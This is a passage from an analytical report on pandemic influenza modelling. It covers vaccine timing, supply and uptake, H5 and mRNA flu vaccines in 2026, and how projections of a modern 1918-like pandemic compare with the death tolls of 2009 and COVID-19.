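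The 57 percent reduction in deaths applies to a virus that countries had already slowed. By 20 April 2020, many governments had ordered people to stay at home, and most of the deaths were still to come. An influenza virus with an R of 2 and no control measures could infect most of the people it would ever infect within 100 days. Cutting the deaths in an uncontrolled influenza scenario by 57 percent to represent a 100-day vaccine would therefore greatly overstate the vaccine's effect.

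### Too few doses, refusal and waning protection

The date of the first dose matters less than the date by which most people at risk are protected. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccination, 45.5 percent of the world's population had received two doses. In 2009, *The novel influenza A (H1N1) virus pandemic* warned that manufacturers probably could not meet demand, and reported that researchers still disagreed on how many doses each person needed. If each person needs two doses instead of one, the same supply protects half as many people.

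Suppose a country of 50 million people receives 2 million doses a week and everyone needs two. Supplying 80 percent of the population would take 40 weeks. In a wave that lasts three months, at most about a quarter of the population would be fully vaccinated by the end, even if the first doses arrived on the first day. Adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response, can help if they let manufacturers use less viral material in each dose.

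Supply was also unequal. By December 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries had completed the initial course of COVID-19 vaccination, compared with under 4 percent in low-income countries. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to cover 20 percent of people in poorer countries by the end of the year. Watson and colleagues blame the shortfall mainly on rich countries that bought much of the supply, companies that did not deliver what they had promised, and doses that arrived close to expiry.

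If every country had reached WHO's target of 40 percent coverage by the end of 2021, an estimated 600,000 more people would have survived. This is far below the 4.8 million deaths that an earlier start could have averted in lower-middle-income countries. The 40 percent scenario enlarges each country's existing campaign rather than starting it earlier, so in countries that started late, many of the extra doses still come after the worst wave. Sending doses to poorer countries earlier would therefore save more lives than sending the same number later.

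A pandemic treaty now promises poorer countries access to vaccines, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that it has no binding enforcement and that the United States is not part of it.

Refusal limits what even a plentiful vaccine can do. If a share c of people are vaccinated and the vaccine prevents a share e of infections, then, ignoring immunity from infection:

**R with vaccination = R × (1 − c × e)**

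If R starts at 2 and a vaccine prevents 70 percent of infections, vaccinating 80 percent of people lowers R to 0.88 and the epidemic shrinks. If only 60 percent accept the vaccine, R is 1.16 and the epidemic grows. A vaccine that prevents 40 percent of infections leaves R at 1.2 even if everyone takes it, though it may still prevent many deaths among people who become infected.

Protection also wanes. At 80 percent coverage, R would rise from 0.88 to 1.44 if the vaccine in this example lost half its effect on infection within six months. An earlier vaccine therefore needs earlier boosters, and Barnsley and colleagues included boosters in their model. They also note that earlier vaccination could have changed how the virus evolved. A variant that evades immunity, such as omicron, might have appeared sooner and reduced the benefit.

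### Pandemic vaccines in late 2026

Europe has vaccines against H5 bird flu, but only enough for people at high risk. In 2024 fifteen European countries agreed to buy 665,000 doses, enough for about 330,000 people, with an option on 40 million more. The whole EU would need nearly 900 million doses, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Assessment* (2026). Even with the full option, the doses would cover less than 5 percent of the population. The vaccine might also match a pandemic strain poorly.

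Few of the people eligible for A(H5) influenza vaccination in the EU/EEA have been vaccinated. ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026) reports a May survey answered by 27 countries. Five had begun vaccinating people such as vets and poultry workers, and uptake was generally low outside laboratories. Finland, which started in 2024, had disappointing uptake among fur and poultry workers. People may be more willing during a pandemic, but modelers should not assume that everyone offered a vaccine will take it.

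Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines could shorten the wait, because manufacturers need only the virus's genetic sequence and do not have to grow the virus in eggs or cells. On 5 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first mRNA influenza vaccine, made by Moderna. In *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine*, Park (2026) reports that the vaccine was up to 27 percent more effective than existing vaccines in a trial of more than 40,000 people over 50. If that means 27 percent fewer cases, and an existing vaccine prevents 40 percent of cases, the new one would prevent about 56 percent.

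The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for seasonal influenza in people aged 50 and older (Reuters, *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*, 2026). In a pandemic that killed young adults, regulators would need evidence for people under 50. Approval was also uncertain, because the FDA at first refused to review the application (Dent, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initially refusing to review it*, 2026).

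The US government has withdrawn much of its support for pandemic vaccines. In May 2025 it cancelled funding for Moderna's H5 vaccine, and in August 2025 the health department announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* describes a similar retreat at the government's main infectious disease research institute. Work continues elsewhere, and Gavi's *Bird flu* lists reports from April and May 2026 on a human trial of a bird flu vaccine. But modelers who expect vaccines to be developed as fast as in 2020 are also assuming public spending on a similar scale.

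A broadly protective vaccine could avoid most of the delay, because governments could stockpile it before anyone knew which virus would cause the next pandemic. It would also reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong strain, as happened before 2009. Vaccinating children against pneumococcus already gives some protection.

A weak vaccine can save more lives than a strong one if it arrives sooner. Suppose that, before a pandemic reaches them, 60 percent of people receive a stored vaccine that halves their risk of dying from it. This prevents 30 percent of deaths, without counting any effect on transmission. A matched vaccine that cuts the risk by 90 percent, but reaches the same 60 percent of people after three quarters of the deaths have occurred, prevents only 13.5 percent of deaths.

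*Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* applies this idea to the group of coronaviruses that includes the causes of SARS and COVID-19. In the model, every country has a stockpile for 40, 60 or 80 percent of its eligible population, which is released once worldwide deaths reach a set number. For influenza with an R of 2, reaching that number nine days later would mean eight times as many infections.

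Releasing a vaccine too early can also cause harm. In 1976 the United States began vaccinating its population after an outbreak of swine influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus did not spread widely, and officials stopped the programme after some vaccinated people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

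## Projections of a modern 1918, tested against 2009 and COVID-19

Projections of US deaths in a modern pandemic like that of 1918 range from about 190,000 to 1.9 million. Nobody can test these totals directly, because no pandemic that severe has happened since. But researchers can use the 2009 pandemic and COVID-19 to check the main assumption behind the lower figures, that wealth and modern medicine would protect rich countries.

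### Murray's regression on income

In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) calculated excess mortality for every country with good death registration from 1918 to 1920. The data covered 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces, according to CIDRAP News (2006). Income per head explained about half the variation in excess mortality between places, and latitude had no significant effect.

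Where income was 10 percent higher, excess mortality was 9 to 10 percent lower. If that relation holds at every level of income, it is close to a simple inverse rule:

**excess death rate = constant ÷ income per head**

Doubling income halves the death rate. A country that lost 2 percent of its people at an income of $1,000 would have lost 0.5 percent at $4,000.

Murray and colleagues applied the 1918 relation between income and mortality to incomes in 2004 and estimated that a similar pandemic would kill 62 million people worldwide, with a range of 51 to 81 million. Developing countries would have 96 percent of the deaths, with close to 30 percent each in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The richest countries would have about 2.5 million deaths. The estimate for the United States was 297,000 deaths, or about 1 per 1,000 people, compared with more than 6 per 1,000 in 1918.

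The projection's weak point is that it uses differences between places in 1918 to predict the effect of changes over time. No country had antibiotics or ventilators in 1918, so, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the gap in death rates between rich and poor places reflected nutrition, other illnesses, living conditions and basic nursing. A rule derived from those differences can't account for what later medicine adds, and it may not describe what happens when a whole country grows richer over 86 years. The range of 51 to 81 million deaths doesn't include this uncertainty.

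Neil Ferguson, in an editorial published with the study, pointed out that the income relation implied a threefold fall in mortality in the developed world since 1918, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". He also noted that nobody knew how influenza would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV. Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, said that rich countries would be lucky to have the medical care of 1918 in a severe pandemic, because their hospitals have almost no spare capacity and they depend on just-in-time deliveries and on drugs made abroad.

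The improvement implied by the projected 62 million deaths depends on the toll assumed for 1918. If the 1918 pandemic killed 50 million people, the same death rate in the population of 2004 would kill about 178 million, so the projection would mean that the risk per person had fallen by almost two thirds. But the lowest modern estimate, 17.4 million, scales to 62 million, which would mean that the risk had not fallen at all.

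Later authors have also mistaken the projection for a measurement. *A comprehensive look at the COVID-19 pandemic death toll* (Simonsen and Viboud, 2021) lists the excess death rate of the 1918 pandemic as 1.0 percent of the world's population, or 75 million deaths at the 2020 population. A footnote traces this to the 62 million deaths projected for 2004, so the rate already includes the benefit of higher incomes. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* repeats the 1.0 percent and 75 million figures as the toll of 1918. If 50 million people died, the actual rate in 1918 was about 2.8 percent.

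### The insurers' simulation

In 2013, the catastrophe modelling company AIR Worldwide simulated a return of the 1918 virus, shortly before it released the model to clients. The simulation used an R0 of 1.8 to 2.48 and case fatality ratios of 0.90 to 1.25 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent in 1918. In the simulation, antivirals were available immediately and vaccines after about six months, both with an average efficacy of 40 to 60 percent. Infections spread between places through air travel and commuting.

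The result was 21 to 33 million deaths worldwide, including 188,000 to 337,000 in the United States and 36,000 to 64,000 in the United Kingdom. The US figure is close to Murray and colleagues' estimate, but the worldwide figure is a third to a half of theirs, so the two estimates differ mainly for poorer countries, where data are scarcest.

AIR also estimates that, since 1918, medical progress has lowered the fatality ratio by almost 90 percent, while more travel has raised the death rate by 30 percent and an older population has raised it by 8 percent. Together, these changes would mean about 86 percent fewer deaths per person (0.1 × 1.3 × 1.08 ≈ 0.14), but AIR gives the overall reduction as nearly 70 percent. The 90 percent may apply only to rich countries, but the article doesn't explain the difference. The 70 percent also fits the worldwide result only if the 1918 pandemic killed about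 23 million people. AIR Worldwide's *What the 1918 Flu Pandemic Can Teach Today's Insurers* (2018) repeats these figures five years later without adding evidence.

AIR's catalogue of more than 18,000 simulated pandemics includes some that are worse than a repeat of 1918, with fatality ratios of 25 to 30 percent even in developed countries and hundreds of millions of deaths. AIR included them because of the threat from bird flu and because a new strain could resist antivirals, vaccine production could fail, and patients could overwhelm hospitals. In their abstract, Murray and colleagues call 62 million deaths a plausible upper bound, but CIDRAP News reports that they also accepted that the next pandemic could be more severe.

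### A worked projection for the United States

Projections usually start from the 1918 pandemic's US toll of 675,000 deaths. Fortune (2021) gives the US population in 1920 as 106 million, so the pandemic killed about 6.4 people per 1,000. At the same rate, a population of 343 million, roughly today's, would have 2.2 million deaths. Three factors can then adjust that number for changes since 1918. The US toll already reflects the closures of 1918, so the calculation assumes that people would respond about as much as they did then.

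**Age and immunity.** In official figures reprinted by the American blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2021), the crude US death rate in 1918 was about 450 per 100,000 above the average of the previous five years. Adjusting for the age structure of a modern population reduces that increase to about 330, which gives a rough age factor of 0.7. AIR's adjustment for ageing is an 8 percent increase, so 1.0 is a reasonable central value. If a new virus killed mainly old people, the factor could be about 2.6, as in the invented age patterns used earlier to illustrate standardisation.

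These values assume a virus that is new to nearly everyone. The 1918 virus itself would infect fewer people today, because many have some immunity to it.

**Medical care.** Under the rich-country conditions modelled by Chien and colleagues, deaths fall to 13 percent of their 1918 level. They would fall to about 40 percent if the virus alone caused 30 percent of the deaths in 1918, and to closer to 60 percent if doctors could have saved none of the soldiers whose lungs showed widespread viral damage.

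**Vaccine timing.** A vaccine that arrives after the main wave prevents almost nothing, so the upper value is 1.0. The central value, 0.9, allows for a late vaccine that still reaches some people in time. The lowest value, 0.43, comes from the modelled effect of a 100-day vaccine on COVID-19 and would apply only if control measures slowed influenza as much as they slowed the coronavirus.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | US deaths if only this factor varies |
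|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and immunity | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 550,000 to 2.1 million |
| Medical care | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 260,000 to 1.2 million |
| Vaccine timing | 0.43 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 380,000 to 880,000 |

With all three factors at their central values, the projection is 2.2 million × 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 790,000 deaths. Medical care has the largest proportional effect, changing the projection by a factor of four to five. The age pattern adds the most deaths, because a virus that killed mainly old people could cancel all the benefit of modern medicine. Vaccine timing matters less only because influenza usually spreads faster than vaccines can be made.

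The total would be about 86,000 if every factor took its lowest value and 3.4 million if every factor took its highest. Neither extreme is likely, though the factors aren't independent. For instance, old patients benefit less from treatment, and a faster epidemic would strain hospitals and outpace vaccination.

The projection also shows the assumptions behind the published estimates. The estimates by AIR and by Murray and colleagues come to roughly 200,000 to 370,000 deaths when scaled to today's population. With the other two factors at their central values, the projection gives totals that low only if medical care, or wealth in general, prevents 80 to 90 percent of the deaths. The figure of 1.9 million deaths in the US government's 2005 plan amounts to setting every factor at 1.

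### What 2009 showed

The 2009 pandemic was the first test of Murray and colleagues' projection, three years after they published it. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* estimates that the pandemic caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths that year. Researchers measured excess deaths in 20 countries that together had about a third of the world's population, and used statistical models to estimate deaths in the others. Including deaths recorded under other causes might double the total.

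Murray and colleagues projected 62 million deaths from a virus like that of 1918. This is at least 300 times the 2009 toll, but the gap doesn't mean the projection failed, because the 2009 virus was far milder. Even a good model of medical progress could not have predicted the 2009 toll without information about how severe the virus would be. Early signs were no better a guide, since alarming reports from Mexico were followed by a mild winter wave in New Zealand.

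The test of the income relation is more useful. The GLaMOR team tried four ways to estimate deaths in countries without data. One was adapted from Murray and colleagues' regression on income and latitude, and neither variable had a statistically significant effect. The team then compared each method's results with separate estimates for five countries, which it had kept out of the model. The table gives deaths per 100,000 people of all ages.

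| Country | Separate estimate | Predicted from income and latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Brazil | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Canada | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Netherlands | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Peru | 6.8 | 0.1 |

The predictions were tolerable for the two rich countries but far too low for Bangladesh, Brazil and Peru. Among people under 65, the method did better in Bangladesh, where it gave 2.6 compared with a separate estimate of 3.0. It still failed badly in Brazil and Peru, and the team rejected it.

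In 2009, Argentina and Mexico had about 5 deaths per 100,000, more than three times the rate in Chile, which had a similar economy. Within Brazil, the wealthier south suffered more than the poorer north. In Europe, richer countries did tend to have lower death rates. Romania's rate was about six times that of Spain, France and Germany, and *An Ecological Study of the Determinants of Differences in 2009 Pandemic Influenza* (Nikolopoulos, Bagos and colleagues, 2011) found lower mortality where governments spent more on health. Income or health care may therefore matter within a region but predict mortality poorly across the world, where earlier exposure to related viruses, climate and the timing of waves also differ.

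The income relation could still hold despite this result. The GLaMOR sample included only one African country and hardly any poor ones, and it missed waves that came after 2009. Evidence on whether the gradient is steep in the poorest countries is therefore lacking.

Dawood and colleagues estimated a worldwide total similar to the GLaMOR team's by assuming that influenza kills more people where respiratory deaths are usually high. They found the highest death rates in Africa, while the GLaMOR team found them in the Americas. The similar totals are weak evidence for either method of extrapolation, because two models can produce similar totals and still be wrong about where the deaths occurred.

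The 2009 toll also looks different when broken down by age. GLaMOR estimated that an ordinary influenza season causes 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths, about as many as the 2009 pandemic. But people under 65 accounted for 19 percent of the deaths in an ordinary season and 62 to 85 percent in the pandemic. A modeller who checked a projection only against total deaths would miss this shift toward younger people, the main thing that made 2009 unusual.

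### Did income predict COVID-19 deaths?

COVID-19 offers a larger test, though it was not influenza. WHO estimates 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, fairly close to the 15.9 million in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*. *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (Wong, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports that people aged 60 and over accounted for 82 percent of WHO's total, and that the annual excess death rate rose from 34 per 100,000 among people in their forties to 1,365 among those over 80.

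Rich countries have a larger share of old people, so comparing whole populations would hide much of any protection that wealth gave. The next table compares only people aged 60 and over.

| World Bank income group | Excess deaths per 100,000 people aged 60+, per year | Share of all excess deaths at that age |
|---|---|---|
| High | 308 | 15% |
| Upper-middle | 423 | 29% |
| Lower-middle | 1,039 | 52% |
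| Low | 752 | 4% |

Old people in poorer countries did die at higher rates, as Murray and colleagues would have expected, but the difference was much smaller than the inverse rule implies. By the World Bank's definitions, income per head in any high-income country is at least twelve times that in any low-income one, so death rates should have differed at least twelvefold. The actual difference was about 2.4-fold, and death rates were higher in lower-middle-income countries than in the poorest. Across all ages, *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* found pooled excess mortality of 150 deaths per 100,000 in upper-middle-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 76 in high-income countries.

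Vaccines can't explain the shallow gradient. Rich countries vaccinated first, which should have widened the gap.

However, the figure for low-income countries is weak, because WHO had monthly death records for only six of the 47 countries in its African region and estimated the others with a statistical model. One of the model's inputs was whether a country had a high income, so the table is not a fully independent test. The middle-income figures are based on better data. Peru, which had full records, had 97 percent more deaths than expected over the two years, the highest increase of any country. The estimate of 4.7 million excess deaths in India (range 3.3 to 6.5 million) is based on records from 17 of its 36 states and territories.

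COVID-19 cast even more doubt on the projections for rich countries. WHO estimates 932,000 excess deaths in the United States in 2020 and 2021, about three times the 297,000 that Murray and colleagues projected for a repeat of 1918 and well above the top of AIR's range. England and Wales had about 67,000 excess deaths in 2020 alone, more than AIR's upper figure for the whole United Kingdom. Worldwide, WHO now estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, which is within AIR's range of 21 to 33 million for a modern 1918.

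COVID-19 showed that wealth and hospitals do not by themselves keep a rich country's deaths to 1 per 1,000 people, even with long closures and a vaccine in eleven months. Ferguson's doubt about the threefold fall therefore looks well founded. COVID-19 is still an imperfect test of the low projections, because it killed mainly old people, of whom rich countries have many, and antibiotics do little against it. An influenza virus that killed young adults through bacterial pneumonia might kill fewer Americans than the coronavirus did.

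### Was COVID-19 worse than 1918?

Some commentators have claimed that COVID-19 was deadlier than the 1918 pandemic in the United States. The claim depends on how they measure the increase in deaths.

Judged by crude death rates, the 1918 pandemic was clearly worse for the United States than COVID-19. The US death rate in 1918 was 33 percent above the average for 1913 to 1917. The whole pandemic killed about 6.4 of every 1,000 Americans, while excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 came to about 2.8 per 1,000.

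The age-adjusted death rate rose more than twice as much in 1918 as in 2020, although the percentage increase was smaller. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, the rate rose from 2,276 deaths per 100,000 in 1917 to 2,542 in 1918, an increase of 266, or 12 percent. From 2019 to 2020 it rose from 715 to 829, an increase of 114, or 16 percent. The economist Frankel, in *The Covid19 death rate looks less bad in historical perspective*, calls comparing the percentages misleading. The percentage is higher in 2020 because ordinary mortality had fallen by more than two thirds.

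Age adjustment also makes 1918 look milder than it was for the people who lived through it, because it gives little weight to young adults. Simonsen and Viboud put the mean age at death at 27 in the 1918 pandemic and about 70 for COVID-19. *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* finds that the average loss of life per person in six European countries was about 30 times greater in 1918 than in 2020. That average is somewhat inflated by Finland, where men lost 247 days each in 1918 and women only 42, presumably because of the civil war that year.

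New York City's first COVID-19 wave came closer to 1918 death rates than any national figure did. *Comparison of Estimated Excess Deaths in New York City* (Faust, Lin and del Rio, 2020) compared October and November 1918 with the two months from 11 March 2020. Deaths from all causes were 287 per 100,000 people a month in 1918, or 2.8 times the usual level, and 202 in 2020, or 4.2 times the usual level. Excess deaths, meaning those above the usual level, were about 185 per 100,000 a month in 1918 and 153 in 2020, which is 17 percent lower.

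That doesn't make the two viruses equally dangerous. New Yorkers in 2020 were older than those in 1918, and they had oxygen, ventilators and intensive care. As Faust and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many of the survivors would have died with the care available in 1918.

Modellers can use crude excess deaths to describe the burden on the society that suffered the pandemic, and age-specific rates to project deaths in another population. A percentage increase over ordinary mortality is the worst measure for such projections, because a 33 percent rise in 1918 represents far more deaths per person than the same rise would now.

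### 1918 as a planning scenario

The US government's scenario of 1.9 million deaths looked excessive beside the projections of Murray and colleagues and AIR, but it looks less so after COVID-19. The United States had about half that many excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a vaccine available for the second year. The scenario was not absurd as a test of whether hospitals, morgues and supply chains could cope, but it was a poor prediction of what the 1918 virus would do today because it left out antibiotics.

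British planners used a *reasonable worst case*, the most severe version of a risk that they considered plausible enough to prepare for. In the 2011 influenza strategy, this meant that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 percent of the sick would die. In a population of 66 million, that would be about 825,000 deaths, or 12.5 per 1,000, almost twice the American death rate in 1918. The scenario was harsher than 1918 had been in most rich countries because it combined a high illness rate with a fatality ratio from before antibiotics.

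The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK had planned for more deaths than the 510,000 that Report 9 projected for Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. But its strategy treated the spread of a pandemic virus as more or less unstoppable and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. It gave too little thought to preventing infections through mass testing, contact tracing and isolation, or to the harm long closures would do. Officials had a separate scenario for a new disease other than influenza, but it assumed at most a few hundred deaths.

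The Inquiry accepted that giving influenza priority was understandable, but objected that planners had in effect excluded other pathogens. The case for keeping a severe influenza scenario remains strong. In the catalogue by Madhav and colleagues, influenza causes almost two thirds of the expected deaths from respiratory pandemics. It also tends to spread faster than COVID-19 did, which would leave less time to build the testing capacity that Britain lacked in 2020.

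Planning for a single scenario with a very large death toll can still leave a country unprepared, because the measures that would work also depend on when infected people pass the virus on, which age groups it kills and how long the pandemic lasts. British planners had fixed the number of deaths but left out most of these other factors.
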